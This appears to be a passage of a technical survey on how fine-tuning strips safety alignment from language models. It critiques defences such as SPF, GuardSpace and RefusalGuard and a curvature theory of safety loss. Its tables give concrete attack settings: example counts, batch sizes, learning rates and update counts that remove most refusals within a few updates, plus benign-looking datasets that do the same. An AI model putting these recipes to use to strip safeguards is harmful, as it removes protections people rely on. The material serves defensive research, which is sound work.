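In their study of gradient spectra, Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each training step, SPF computes the safety gradient for a single refusal. If this gradient has a negative inner product with the task gradient, SPF removes the top ten or so output directions of the safety gradient from each matrix of the task gradient. It leaves all other steps unchanged.

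Harmful training raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5% without SPF, but only to 1.9% with it. With SPF, the rates for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also stayed within half a percentage point of their starting values. When Llama was trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, SPF lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 0.0% and mathematics accuracy from 84.9% to 84.7%. Removing ten directions was enough, and removing 100 or 1,000 noticeably reduced mathematics accuracy while adding little safety.

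Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to expect protection. If a step is perpendicular to the safety gradient, the safety loss can rise only through curvature, by at most

½ Lη²‖g‖²,

where L is the highest curvature of the safety loss, η the learning rate and g the projected gradient. The proof assumes that the step is perpendicular to the entire safety gradient. The top ten directions hold 85–90% of that gradient's energy, so the rest is still about a third as long as the whole and can conflict with the task. The proof also concerns plain gradient descent, and the experiments used AdamW.

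In some runs, SPF made the model safer than it was at the start. The attack success rate on Mistral was 23.6% before training on mathematics, 29.4% after ordinary training and 1.8% after SPF. SPF leaves a training step unchanged if it agrees with the safety gradient, and Zhang and colleagues attribute such improvements to these steps. That is possible, but they measure safety only on harmful prompts, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

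SPF has no experimental control with random directions. A random subspace appears only in the convergence proof, which assumes that the safety directions are unrelated to the task gradient. That assumption is wrong for harmful data, where the safety and task gradients are strongly opposed.

### Leaving the response to harmful prompts unchanged

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, a different group, restrict which inputs an update can affect. Their method, GuardSpace, runs the aligned model on 520 harmful prompts and records the inputs X that each layer receives. It then builds a projector P onto the null space of these inputs, meaning the input directions that the harmful prompts do not use. A LoRA update BA becomes BAP, and since PX = 0,

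(W + BAP)X = WX.

For example, if all harmful inputs lay along the first input axis, training could change every column of the matrix except the first. The recorded prompts would then produce the same outputs as before training at every layer, and so the same first word of the answer, which often determines whether the model refuses.

In practice, the equality can only be approximate. With at least eight tokens each, 520 prompts give more than 4,096 input vectors, enough to span the input space of most of Llama-2's matrices and leave no exact null space. The method presumably treats very small values as zero.

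GuardSpace also splits the weights into parts that are more and less relevant to safety. It freezes the more relevant parts and starts the LoRA matrices from the 128 least relevant pieces. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 training examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K:

| Method | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
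| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| GuardSpace without the null-space projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all of the protection. Freezing the parts of the weights most relevant to safety hardly helped by itself, so training could evidently remove refusals by changing other weights. Safe LoRA did much worse here than in its own paper, although the training data here mixed harmful and useful examples. Full GuardSpace also kept harmful replies at about 3% in Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary LoRA's.

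Zhang and colleagues at GuardSpace varied the prompts used to build the projector, and three collections of risky prompts all worked. With only 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, compared with 4–6% with more than about 220. More prompts describe harmful inputs better, but they also leave fewer directions for training, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The study doesn't include a random projector of equal rank or one built from harmless prompts. The harmless-prompt projector would be even more informative, because harmful and harmless prompts share the chat format and many common words.

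### Why these defences might work

The defences may work only by shrinking the update. This seems likely for the fast variant of Safe LoRA but much less plausible for SPF and GuardSpace, because shrinking should also reduce what the model learns from useful data. In Ponkshe and colleagues' Llama-2 runs, using a random quarter of the directions limited the rise in harmfulness to a tenth of its full size, but also lost about 70% of the gain in mathematics. SPF and GuardSpace kept nearly all of that gain or improved on it. They may still shrink harmful gradients a great deal, but if so they do it selectively, and what they select is still an open question.

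A second possibility is that a subspace works better when it comes from current gradients than from an old weight difference. SPF finds the directions that conflict with refusals at the present weights. The alignment update comes from a long training run that taught the model many things, and the harmful update has no more of its energy along that run's main directions than expected by chance. Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result for alignment directions therefore doesn't carry over to SPF. But recomputing the subspace does not seem essential. GuardSpace fixes its projector before training starts and kept the attack success rate near its starting level for eight epochs, although Springer and colleagues argue that fixed projections should fail as training continues. Without the projector, the rate rose above 20% after six or seven epochs. Choosing the subspace from the model's response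 to harmful prompts may matter more than updating it.

The third possibility is that refusals depend on a few directions which other abilities also use. SPF's success does not rule this out. Blocking the refusal directions lowered the mathematics score by only 0.2 percentage points, but mathematics gradients spread over many directions, with less than half of their energy in their own top ten. If ten directions served both refusals and mathematics, training could still improve mathematics through the others. The small drop therefore shows that mathematics can improve without these directions, but not that they are specific to safety. This is enough for a defence if the organisation running the training applies the projection, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune without it.

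Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that sensitive directions serve several purposes favours this third account, but they tested much larger subspaces from a different source. A direct test would apply their controls to SPF. It would measure how much of the mathematics gradient lies in the ten blocked directions (chance predicts 0.24%), then block ten leading directions from harmless answers instead. If that also preserved refusals, the protection would come from blocking generally sensitive directions. If only blocking the refusal directions worked, and mathematics gradients overlapped with them no more than chance predicts, the case for a small safety subspace would be much stronger.

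## The curvature theory of safety loss under harmless training data

Models trained on ordinary instructions or mathematics often start answering harmful requests, and *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that some defences against this make it worse. This needs explaining if safety depends on a few directions in weight space, because training on an unrelated task should barely move the weights along them. Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to a training path that misses these directions at first but later bends into them. According to their theory, the safety loss then grows as the fourth power of training time, but they have not measured that growth, and their proof relies on a condition that they do not state in the main theorem.

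### Three conditions

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights θ*, and let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Multiplying H by a small move gives the resulting change in the gradient. F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. Its d directions of highest curvature form the sensitive subspace, and P projects onto that subspace. The theory assumes three things:

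- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the d directions has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient almost misses the sensitive subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards the subspace as training proceeds: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The vector Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the gradient. F^½ stretches each direction by the square root of its curvature, so half the squared length of a stretched update equals the safety loss from the original update. The coupling γ therefore already accounts for how much safety loss a movement causes.

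### From a bend to a fourth power

Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous downhill motion, dθ/dt = −g(θ), where t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The path starts with velocity −g. Its acceleration is the rate of change of −g along the path, which is −H times the velocity, or Hg. To second order,

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³),

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ for small t. Projecting onto the sensitive subspace removes nearly all of the first term, so movement in the subspace comes mainly from the second and grows as t². The safety loss is half the squared stretched distance:

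½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. If the first gradient already has a component of length c in the subspace, the distance grows as ct and the loss is at least ½λc²t², so doubling the time multiplies this bound by 4. Harmful data presumably produce such a gradient.

An example with two weights shows the difference. Weight a serves the new task and weight s serves safety. The safety loss is 50s², so its curvature along s is 100. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.1as. Its initial slope is −1 along a and zero along s, so the first step does not change s. As a grows, the slope along s becomes −0.1a, so s begins to move. After training time t, a is approximately t and s is approximately 0.05t². The table compares this path with one on which s moves at a constant rate of 0.1 from the start.

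| Time t | s on the bent path | Safety loss | s on the straight path | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.4 | 8 |

### What the proof leaves open

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of ½γt² − εt − O(t³) on the stretched distance. The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, before t = 2ε/γ. The version in their appendix multiplies ε by the square root of the largest curvature, which is 10 in the two-weight example, so the uninformative period would be ten times as long. The expansion also holds only for short times, so the theorem is useful only if the bound becomes positive before the expansion breaks down. We don't know whether this happens in any real model.

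The published law has a minor error as well. It gives the loss as at least proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already contains the curvature, so the extra λ counts it twice. This matters when comparing models with different curvatures. In the example, PHg has length 0.1 and γ is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 0.125 at t = 1. The last line of the proof in the appendix has no λ.

More seriously, the proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a loss of order t⁴. For short times t³ is larger, so the error could cancel the whole effect. Suppose the safety loss in the example is 50(s − 0.05a²)² instead of 50s². It has the same curvatures at the starting point, and all three conditions hold with the same γ. But the floor of the safe valley now bends the same way as the training path, so at t = 2 the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2. The three conditions therefore do not guarantee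 the safety loss that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable".

Their appendix partly addresses this. It allows the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, which subtracts another ρt² from the bound. This is the same order as the coupling term, so the fourth-power law holds only if γ is large enough compared with ρ. They require γ > ρ, but their own bound needs γ > 2ρ. In the main text, they nevertheless say that rotation adds only constant-factor and lower-order corrections. Four of the same researchers are more careful in places in a June 2026 abstract, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), whose title seems to belong to a different paper. They say that curvature "can" cause drift and that fixed first-order protection "can" fail, though they still call the three conditions sufficient to guarantee degradation.

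Springer and colleagues also conclude that projection defences only delay the damage. Their theorem doesn't show this, because it describes training without a projection. A defence that removes the sensitive component at every step keeps s at zero in the first example, however strong the coupling is. It fails only if the valley bends. In the second example, holding s at zero produces a loss of 2 at t = 2, so the defence would cause the damage that ordinary training avoids. The danger to a fixed projection is therefore that the sensitive subspace rotates, which Springer and colleagues treat as a side issue.

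Two other assumptions leave out effects that would appear sooner than fourth-power growth. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe answers, so the safety loss has zero slope at the start. Real aligned models answer some harmful requests, and if a small weight change could make them safer, the opposite change makes them less safe in proportion to its size. The loss then grows linearly with time at first. The appendix uses a weaker assumption, but it also fails if any small weight change improves safety.

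The theory also describes plain gradient descent, but AdamW's rescaling can move a step into the sensitive subspace even if the gradient is exactly perpendicular to it. This effect was small in the over-refusal experiments.

### Does a fourth power explain sudden failure?

Springer and colleagues present the fourth-power law as an explanation for rapid safety collapse. But the bent path in the table does less damage than the straight one until t = 2. Its damage is fast only compared with a first-order analysis, which predicts none. They also cite the loss of refusals within five steps as a case to explain, but this looks more like the effect of a first gradient that already overlaps with the directions that affect safety.

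The fourth power makes the change somewhat more abrupt. The loss rises from a tenth of any threshold to the threshold itself in the last 44% of the time taken to reach it, compared with the last 68% for quadratic growth. The difference is modest, and the way answers are scored can produce a much sharper jump by itself.

The theory defines safety loss as a change in likelihood, but a model either refuses or doesn't. In the earlier example with two possible replies, the model starts with log-odds of 4 in favour of refusal and refuses until they fall to zero. At that point the true likelihood loss is 0.60, but the quadratic formula gives 0.14, so it underestimates the loss by a factor of about four just where the behaviour changes. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses the same formula to define an ellipsoid of safe weight changes, which would be too large in this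 example.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) analyse the probability of a safe answer directly. With two possible replies, lowering the log-odds of refusal by a small amount δ lowers its probability p by p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.018 when the log-odds are 4 and 0.25 when they are zero, so the same change in log-odds lowers p 14 times as much when the model is undecided. A steady fall in the log-odds therefore makes p decline slowly and then quickly, even along a straight path. Their full formula applies the factor at each token and weights it by the probability that the model reaches that token, which makes the opening words especially important.

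In this theory, harmless data can also weaken safety from the first step. Training on new answers makes the model's current answers less likely, so a model that mostly gives safe answers becomes less likely to give them. Huang and colleagues call this a rebound force and predict that it is stronger when the safe answers closely resemble one another, as stock refusals do. How much training on a mathematics example changes the response to a harmful prompt still depends on the overlap between their gradients, and Huang and colleagues assume that the relative structure of these gradients stays roughly constant.

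Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that, for a least-squares loss, fine-tuning must change unrelated behaviour by at least an amount that depends on the overlap between tangent spaces, which describe the output changes that small weight changes can produce. Neither account requires the fine-tuning path to curve. Distinguishing them from the curvature theory requires measurements during the first few steps, because they differ from it on whether the early overlap is negligible.

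### Fisher spectra from 100 safe answers

Springer and colleagues first tested for low-rank sensitivity. They took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and computed each answer's gradient for every weight matrix. Each gradient has millions of entries, so they compressed it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection before building the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its perpendicular directions, fell steeply in every layer and for every type of weight matrix.

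Some of this steepness was guaranteed. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero. The decline within the first 100 is more informative, but a component shared by all the gradients would cause a steep decline for any kind of text. Springer and colleagues do not show the same spectrum for ordinary answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares safety with general usefulness and finds that fewer directions account for most of the curvature in safety, which supports the low-rank condition.

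The same study gives less support to the idea that aligned models sit in a sharp region of the loss landscape. Alignment made the safety curvature much smaller and flatter. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it again, mainly in the output projections of the last MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). Refusals fell much more sharply than accuracy on SciQ, a test of science questions, which fell by about 10%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* concludes that the renewed curvature makes refusals fragile.

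Weakening refusals could instead be causing the rise in measured curvature. In the model with two replies, curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse and rises 14-fold by the time the model is undecided. Researchers also disagree about whether the geometry changes much at all. Nguyen, Le and Tran report that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss landscapes for harmful content.

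### The overlap score

To connect curvature with behaviour, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score,

vᵀFv,

where v is the change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning, compressed in the same way as the gradients. Apart from a factor of two, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, both with all weights trainable and with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the answers to 520 AdvBench prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

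| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
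| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce safety, but the size of the effect varies widely. Training on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, but hardly affected Llama. The learning rate may explain some of this difference, since it was twice as high for Qwen. With LoRA, Llama's harmfulness score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after training on either summaries or mathematics, so Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness isn't quite true.

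Under full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics scored much lower. Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary-looking examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient similarity, was an exception. Training on it made both models harmful, but its score was not clearly higher than those of the harmless sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this.

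That one exception weakens the result considerably. Unlike the bad advice, Alpaca Top 100 looks harmless to a reader, and it is the only set in the dangerous group that does, so a geometric warning would be most useful there. The mathematics data seem to be another miss for Qwen, with a harmfulness of 3.42 and a low overlap score.

The random projection also limits what the score can detect. Two perpendicular vectors have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, after compression to 4,096 numbers. An update that misses every safety gradient therefore still receives a score of about

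Tr(F)‖Δ‖²/4,096,

where Δ is the update before compression. This depends on the length of the update and not on its direction. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, it is about a thousand times the true score of a random update. Some of the difference between datasets could simply be that bad advice moves the weights further. Length alone is not a dependable guide to damage either: *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* finds that updates of similar length can have very different effects on general abilities. Dividing the score by the squared length would show how much the direction contributes. Another useful comparison would be the similarity between the alignment data and the fine-tuning data, which Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, investigate as a cause of lost safety.

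With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new leading directions into the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor predictor of harmfulness. LoRA produced the most harmful model for both Qwen and Llama, and many developers use it for fine-tuning.

The score can be calculated only after fine-tuning, because it depends on the weight change. Springer and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a way to assess risk before deployment from the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. Once the model is fine-tuned, a developer can test it on harmful prompts directly, though the score could still be useful to someone who lacks such prompts or wants to know which layers changed. Unlike the score, the gradient similarity that He and colleagues used can rank examples before anyone trains on them.

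These experiments test the quadratic safety loss, not the fourth-power law. The reported scores all come from finished models, so a high overlap score could come from a path that curved into the sensitive subspace or from one that pointed into it from the start. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure γ, compare it with ρ, or estimate the exponent.

This test looks feasible because the theory needs only the product Hg, which can be approximated well from two gradients at slightly different weights. Springer and colleagues say that second-order analysis is computationally prohibitive, which is certainly true of computing the full matrix H. After estimating Hg, researchers could record the log-probability of fixed refusals over the first few dozen small steps. On logarithmic axes, a slope near 4 would support the curvature theory, while a slope near 1 or 2 would point to a loss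 of safety that begins with the first gradient.

### Guard models and the geometry of activations

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *TamperBench*, studied the geometry of a model's activations instead of its weights. They tested guard models, which check whether a prompt is harmful before another model answers it. They trained each guard on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples for three epochs, about 190 updates, using rank-8 LoRA with the original weights compressed to four bits.

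Before and after training, they recorded activations for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts (with some repeats) and measured how well the two groups separated. Their Fisher score, which is unrelated to the Fisher information matrix, divides the distance between the groups' averages by the spread within them. They also used CKA, which compares how a model arranges the same inputs before and after training and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. The refusal rates below come from only 20 prompts.

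| Guard model | Refusals, before → after | Fisher score, before → after | CKA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that these measures predict safety better than the distance the activations moved. Only the Granite Guardian results support this. LlamaGuard refused slightly more often as its two groups of prompts moved closer together, and WildGuard refused less often as its Fisher score rose. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had the same CKA, although their refusal rates changed in opposite directions.

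The refusal rate is also an odd measure for guard models, which are meant to classify prompts. An untouched LlamaGuard gave neither a refusal nor a harmful answer in 90% of cases, probably because a label such as "unsafe" counts as neither. In a separate test on four collections of harmful prompts, the attack success rate against WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which is better evidence of real damage.

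The collapse of Granite Guardian looks too complete to be an ordinary loss of safety. After training, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts and the cosine between old and new activations were both 0.00. This would happen if the final activations had all become zero, for instance through a numerical failure. Hossain and colleagues also report that 77% of the change in activations lay in their safety subspace, which they take as a sign that training overwrites safety directions in particular. If the activations did become zero, the 77% only measures how much of the original activations lay in that subspace. They found no such collapse in the other two models, so their suggestion that guards are unusually fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions is based on this one case.

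Hossain and colleagues' defence penalises changes to activations inside the safety subspace during training. It kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75% and reduced WildGuard's attack success rate to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. The penalty weights each direction using the average squared activation along it. Hossain and colleagues describe these weights as curvature from the Fisher information, but they measure how large the activations are, not how strongly the output depends on them. The defence may well work, but its success is not evidence that curvature causes the loss of safety.

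## Step counts observed in harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs on harmful data are the most direct test of what the geometric explanations imply about speed. In runs with enough published settings to count updates, aligned models lost most of their refusals within about five to ten updates. In the best-documented run, about a fifth of the refusals disappeared in the first two updates, so there was no long initial plateau. But researchers have tested their models at too few points during training to tell whether the models crossed the edge of a basin or changed gradually until they passed a threshold.

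### Published counts

The number of updates follows from three settings:

updates = epochs × (examples ÷ batch size, rounded up).

With 100 examples and a batch size of 64, an epoch has two updates, one on 64 examples and one on the remaining 36.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* gives the fullest record. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and reported the attack success rate after two, four and six updates. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and on a mixture of harmful and safe ones. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to train five models on ten synthetic harmful examples. The table includes these runs and the ten-example Llama run that Qi, Zeng and colleagues published in 2023.

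| Study | Model | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Learning rate | Updates | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.00005 | 5 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 64 | 1 | 0.00002 | 2 | 1.5% → 22.4% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 64 | 2 | 0.00002 | 4 | 1.5% → 76.4% |
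| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 64 | 3 | 0.00002 | 6 | 1.5% → 87.9% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 64 | 25 | 0.00002 | About 50 | 1.5% → 88.9% |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 100 | 64 | 25 | 0.000005 | About 50 | 1.8% → 81.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.2% → 85.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 50 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.2% → 90.2% |
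| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.2% → 95.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 and 100 safe | Not stated | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 10 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.5% → 89.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 50 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.5% → 94.0% |
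| Peng and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 100 | Not stated | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.5% → 96.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 100 and 100 safe | Not stated | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.5% → 1.3% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated → 70.5% |
| Asif and Amiri | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated → 71.0% |

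Peng and colleagues say they followed the training settings of the 2023 study, which put its ten examples in a single batch. If they did the same, their ten-example runs also had five updates.

Two runs on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fall in the same range. Lee and colleagues used about six updates, and Zhang and colleagues used ten in their study of safety-preserving fine-tuning. Larger models also lost their refusals after training on very little data. Ten examples were enough for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model in the table, and Hossain and colleagues used 64 examples to attack still larger models.

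The number of updates means little without the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Six updates at a learning rate of 0.00002 can move a weight only about half as far as five at 0.00005. Yet the six-update run raised the attack success rate to 87.9%, while the five-update run raised it only to 50.0%, although both studies used the same test instructions and scoring. The most likely reason is that the six-update run trained on a hundred examples and the other on ten. A hundred examples may push the weights towards compliance in general, whereas ten also push them towards ten particular topics.

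### VISAGE as a predictor

Peng and colleagues argue that VISAGE, their measure of the average depth of a safety basin, predicts how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning. Llama-2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna. After fine-tuning on only harmful examples, its attack success rate was lower than Vicuna's at every dataset size, by 4.0 points with 10 examples, 3.8 with 50 and 1.3 with 100.

Ranking two models correctly is very little support, because a score unrelated to fine-tuning would do so half the time. Repeating the comparison with more examples doesn't add any models. Sampling error alone is up to about two percentage points for a difference between two rates measured on 520 prompts, and Peng and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Ranking the models by their attack success rates before training, 0.2% and 2.5%, would have given the same order without any landscape measurement.

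The results also don't measure speed. Peng and colleagues say that the two models leave their basins at different speeds, but the table gives attack success only after five epochs, when both models had lost nearly all their refusals. A better test would compare VISAGE with the number of updates needed to reach a fixed attack success rate, such as 50%, across more models. Lee and colleagues' six models would be a good start, because they differed in the minimum number of examples needed to remove their refusals.

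The mixed runs are better evidence about geometry. They had twice as many examples and twice as many epochs as the runs on 100 harmful examples, so at the same batch size they had about four times as many updates. Refusals still survived in both models, so the number of updates matters much less than their direction. Peng and colleagues explain this by saying the mixed run stayed inside the basin, but the basin is defined by low attack success, so this mostly restates the result. The simpler explanation is that half the examples trained the model to refuse and cancelled much of the harmful gradient.

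### The shape of the fall

If all prompts shared one basin edge, attack success would stay flat for several updates and then jump. If the log-odds of refusal instead fell steadily, as the threshold account assumes, attack success would follow an S-shaped curve, because the model would start complying first with the prompts it had refused by a small margin.

The threshold account can be fitted to the Llama-2 run of Qi and colleagues (2024). Suppose the refusal margins of the test prompts follow a bell curve, and each update lowers all of them equally. The attack success rate is then the share of prompts whose margin has fallen below zero, and the inverse normal distribution function Φ⁻¹ converts it into the distance the bell curve has moved:

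| Updates | Attack success | Φ⁻¹ of the rate | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | −2.17 | |
| 2 | 22.4% | −0.76 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 1.17 | 0.45 |

The margins fell at almost the same speed in the first two pairs of updates, by about 0.7 standard deviations per update, and the typical prompt changed from refusal to compliance after about three updates. A steady decline therefore describes the first four updates well, although this is only a modest check because a starting point and a speed are fitted to three measurements. The later slowdown is expected, since the full run of 25 epochs ended at only 88.9%.

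A basin edge is harder to exclude. If the edge lies at a different distance for each prompt, the basin account predicts the same S-shaped curve. Also, at this learning rate, a single full step is far longer than the whole harmful run that Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model could cross a narrow plateau unobserved within the first update.

Power-law growth fits this run poorly. In the curvature theory, the training path bends into the sensitive directions, and movement along them grows with the square of training time. The margins should therefore fall three times as far in the second pair of updates as in the first, but the measured ratio is 1.05. This suggests that harmful gradients point into the sensitive directions from the start. It doesn't refute the theory, which concerns harmless data.

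The other studies have too few measurements to distinguish between the accounts. Peng and colleagues' checkpoints are one epoch apart, with an unknown number of updates between them. Chen and colleagues' ten-step run has no attack success rate for individual steps. Researchers would need to train at a much lower learning rate and, after every update, measure both the attack success rate and the probability of the refusal's opening words.

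### Refusal directions during training

Asif and Amiri have more checkpoints, but they track activations instead of weights. They first find a few directions in the aligned model's activations that control refusal. These directions span a refusal subspace, and adding them together in non-negative amounts gives a "refusal cone". During training, they measure four things on harmful prompts:

- Alignment is the cosine between an activation and its projection onto the refusal subspace.
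- Magnitude is the length of that projection, relative to the start.
- Cone drift compares the original subspace with one recomputed from the current model, and is 0 if they are identical.
- Interference is the length of the part of the training-induced change that lies in the subspace, divided by the length of the whole change.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under ordinary fine-tuning were:

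| Checkpoint | Alignment | Magnitude | Cone drift | Interference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

Attack success rises from the first checkpoint onwards, by 3 to 6 points per 100, without a plateau or any lasting acceleration. Asif and Amiri don't state the training data for this table or whether the checkpoint numbers count updates. The final row matches their results for representation fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. If the whole table comes from that method, the original weights never changed, and the curve can't show a model leaving a basin in weight space.

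The data may not have been harmful either. LoRA training on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama to 69–75% on three test sets, whereas LoRA training on harmless mathematics problems raised it to 34–39%. The 41% in the table is much closer to the range for harmless data.

Two of the four measures, alignment and magnitude, also describe the same effect. Alignment is the magnitude of the projection divided by the length of the whole activation. The two fall in almost the same proportion, so the length of the activations hardly changed. Interference is more informative. The cone has four dimensions and the activations have 4,096, so a random change would score about √(4/4,096) = 0.03. The measured value is four times this at the start and fifteen times at the end.

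Asif and Amiri conclude that damage to the refusal geometry causes the loss of refusals. The table shows only that both grow during training, as would almost anything else that changes steadily. Their defence, which penalises changes to activations inside the refusal subspace, is better evidence. At a moderate strength, it lowered the final attack success rate from 41% to 12%, and after training on ten harmful examples, it kept Llama's rate at or below 2%. But accuracy on GSM8K was also lower, at 67% compared with 76% for LoRA. They also vary the cone's dimension, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but they don't test a penalty on an unrelated subspace of the same size, so part of the protection could come from restricting changes to activations in general.

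### The first few answer tokens

Qi and colleagues (2024) attribute the fast removal of safety behaviour to where alignment acts, which seems to be mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model answered 68.6% of these instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned model gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. On harmful answers, the two models' token probabilities differed most at the first few tokens.

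The probability of a harmful answer is a product,

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest given the first token),

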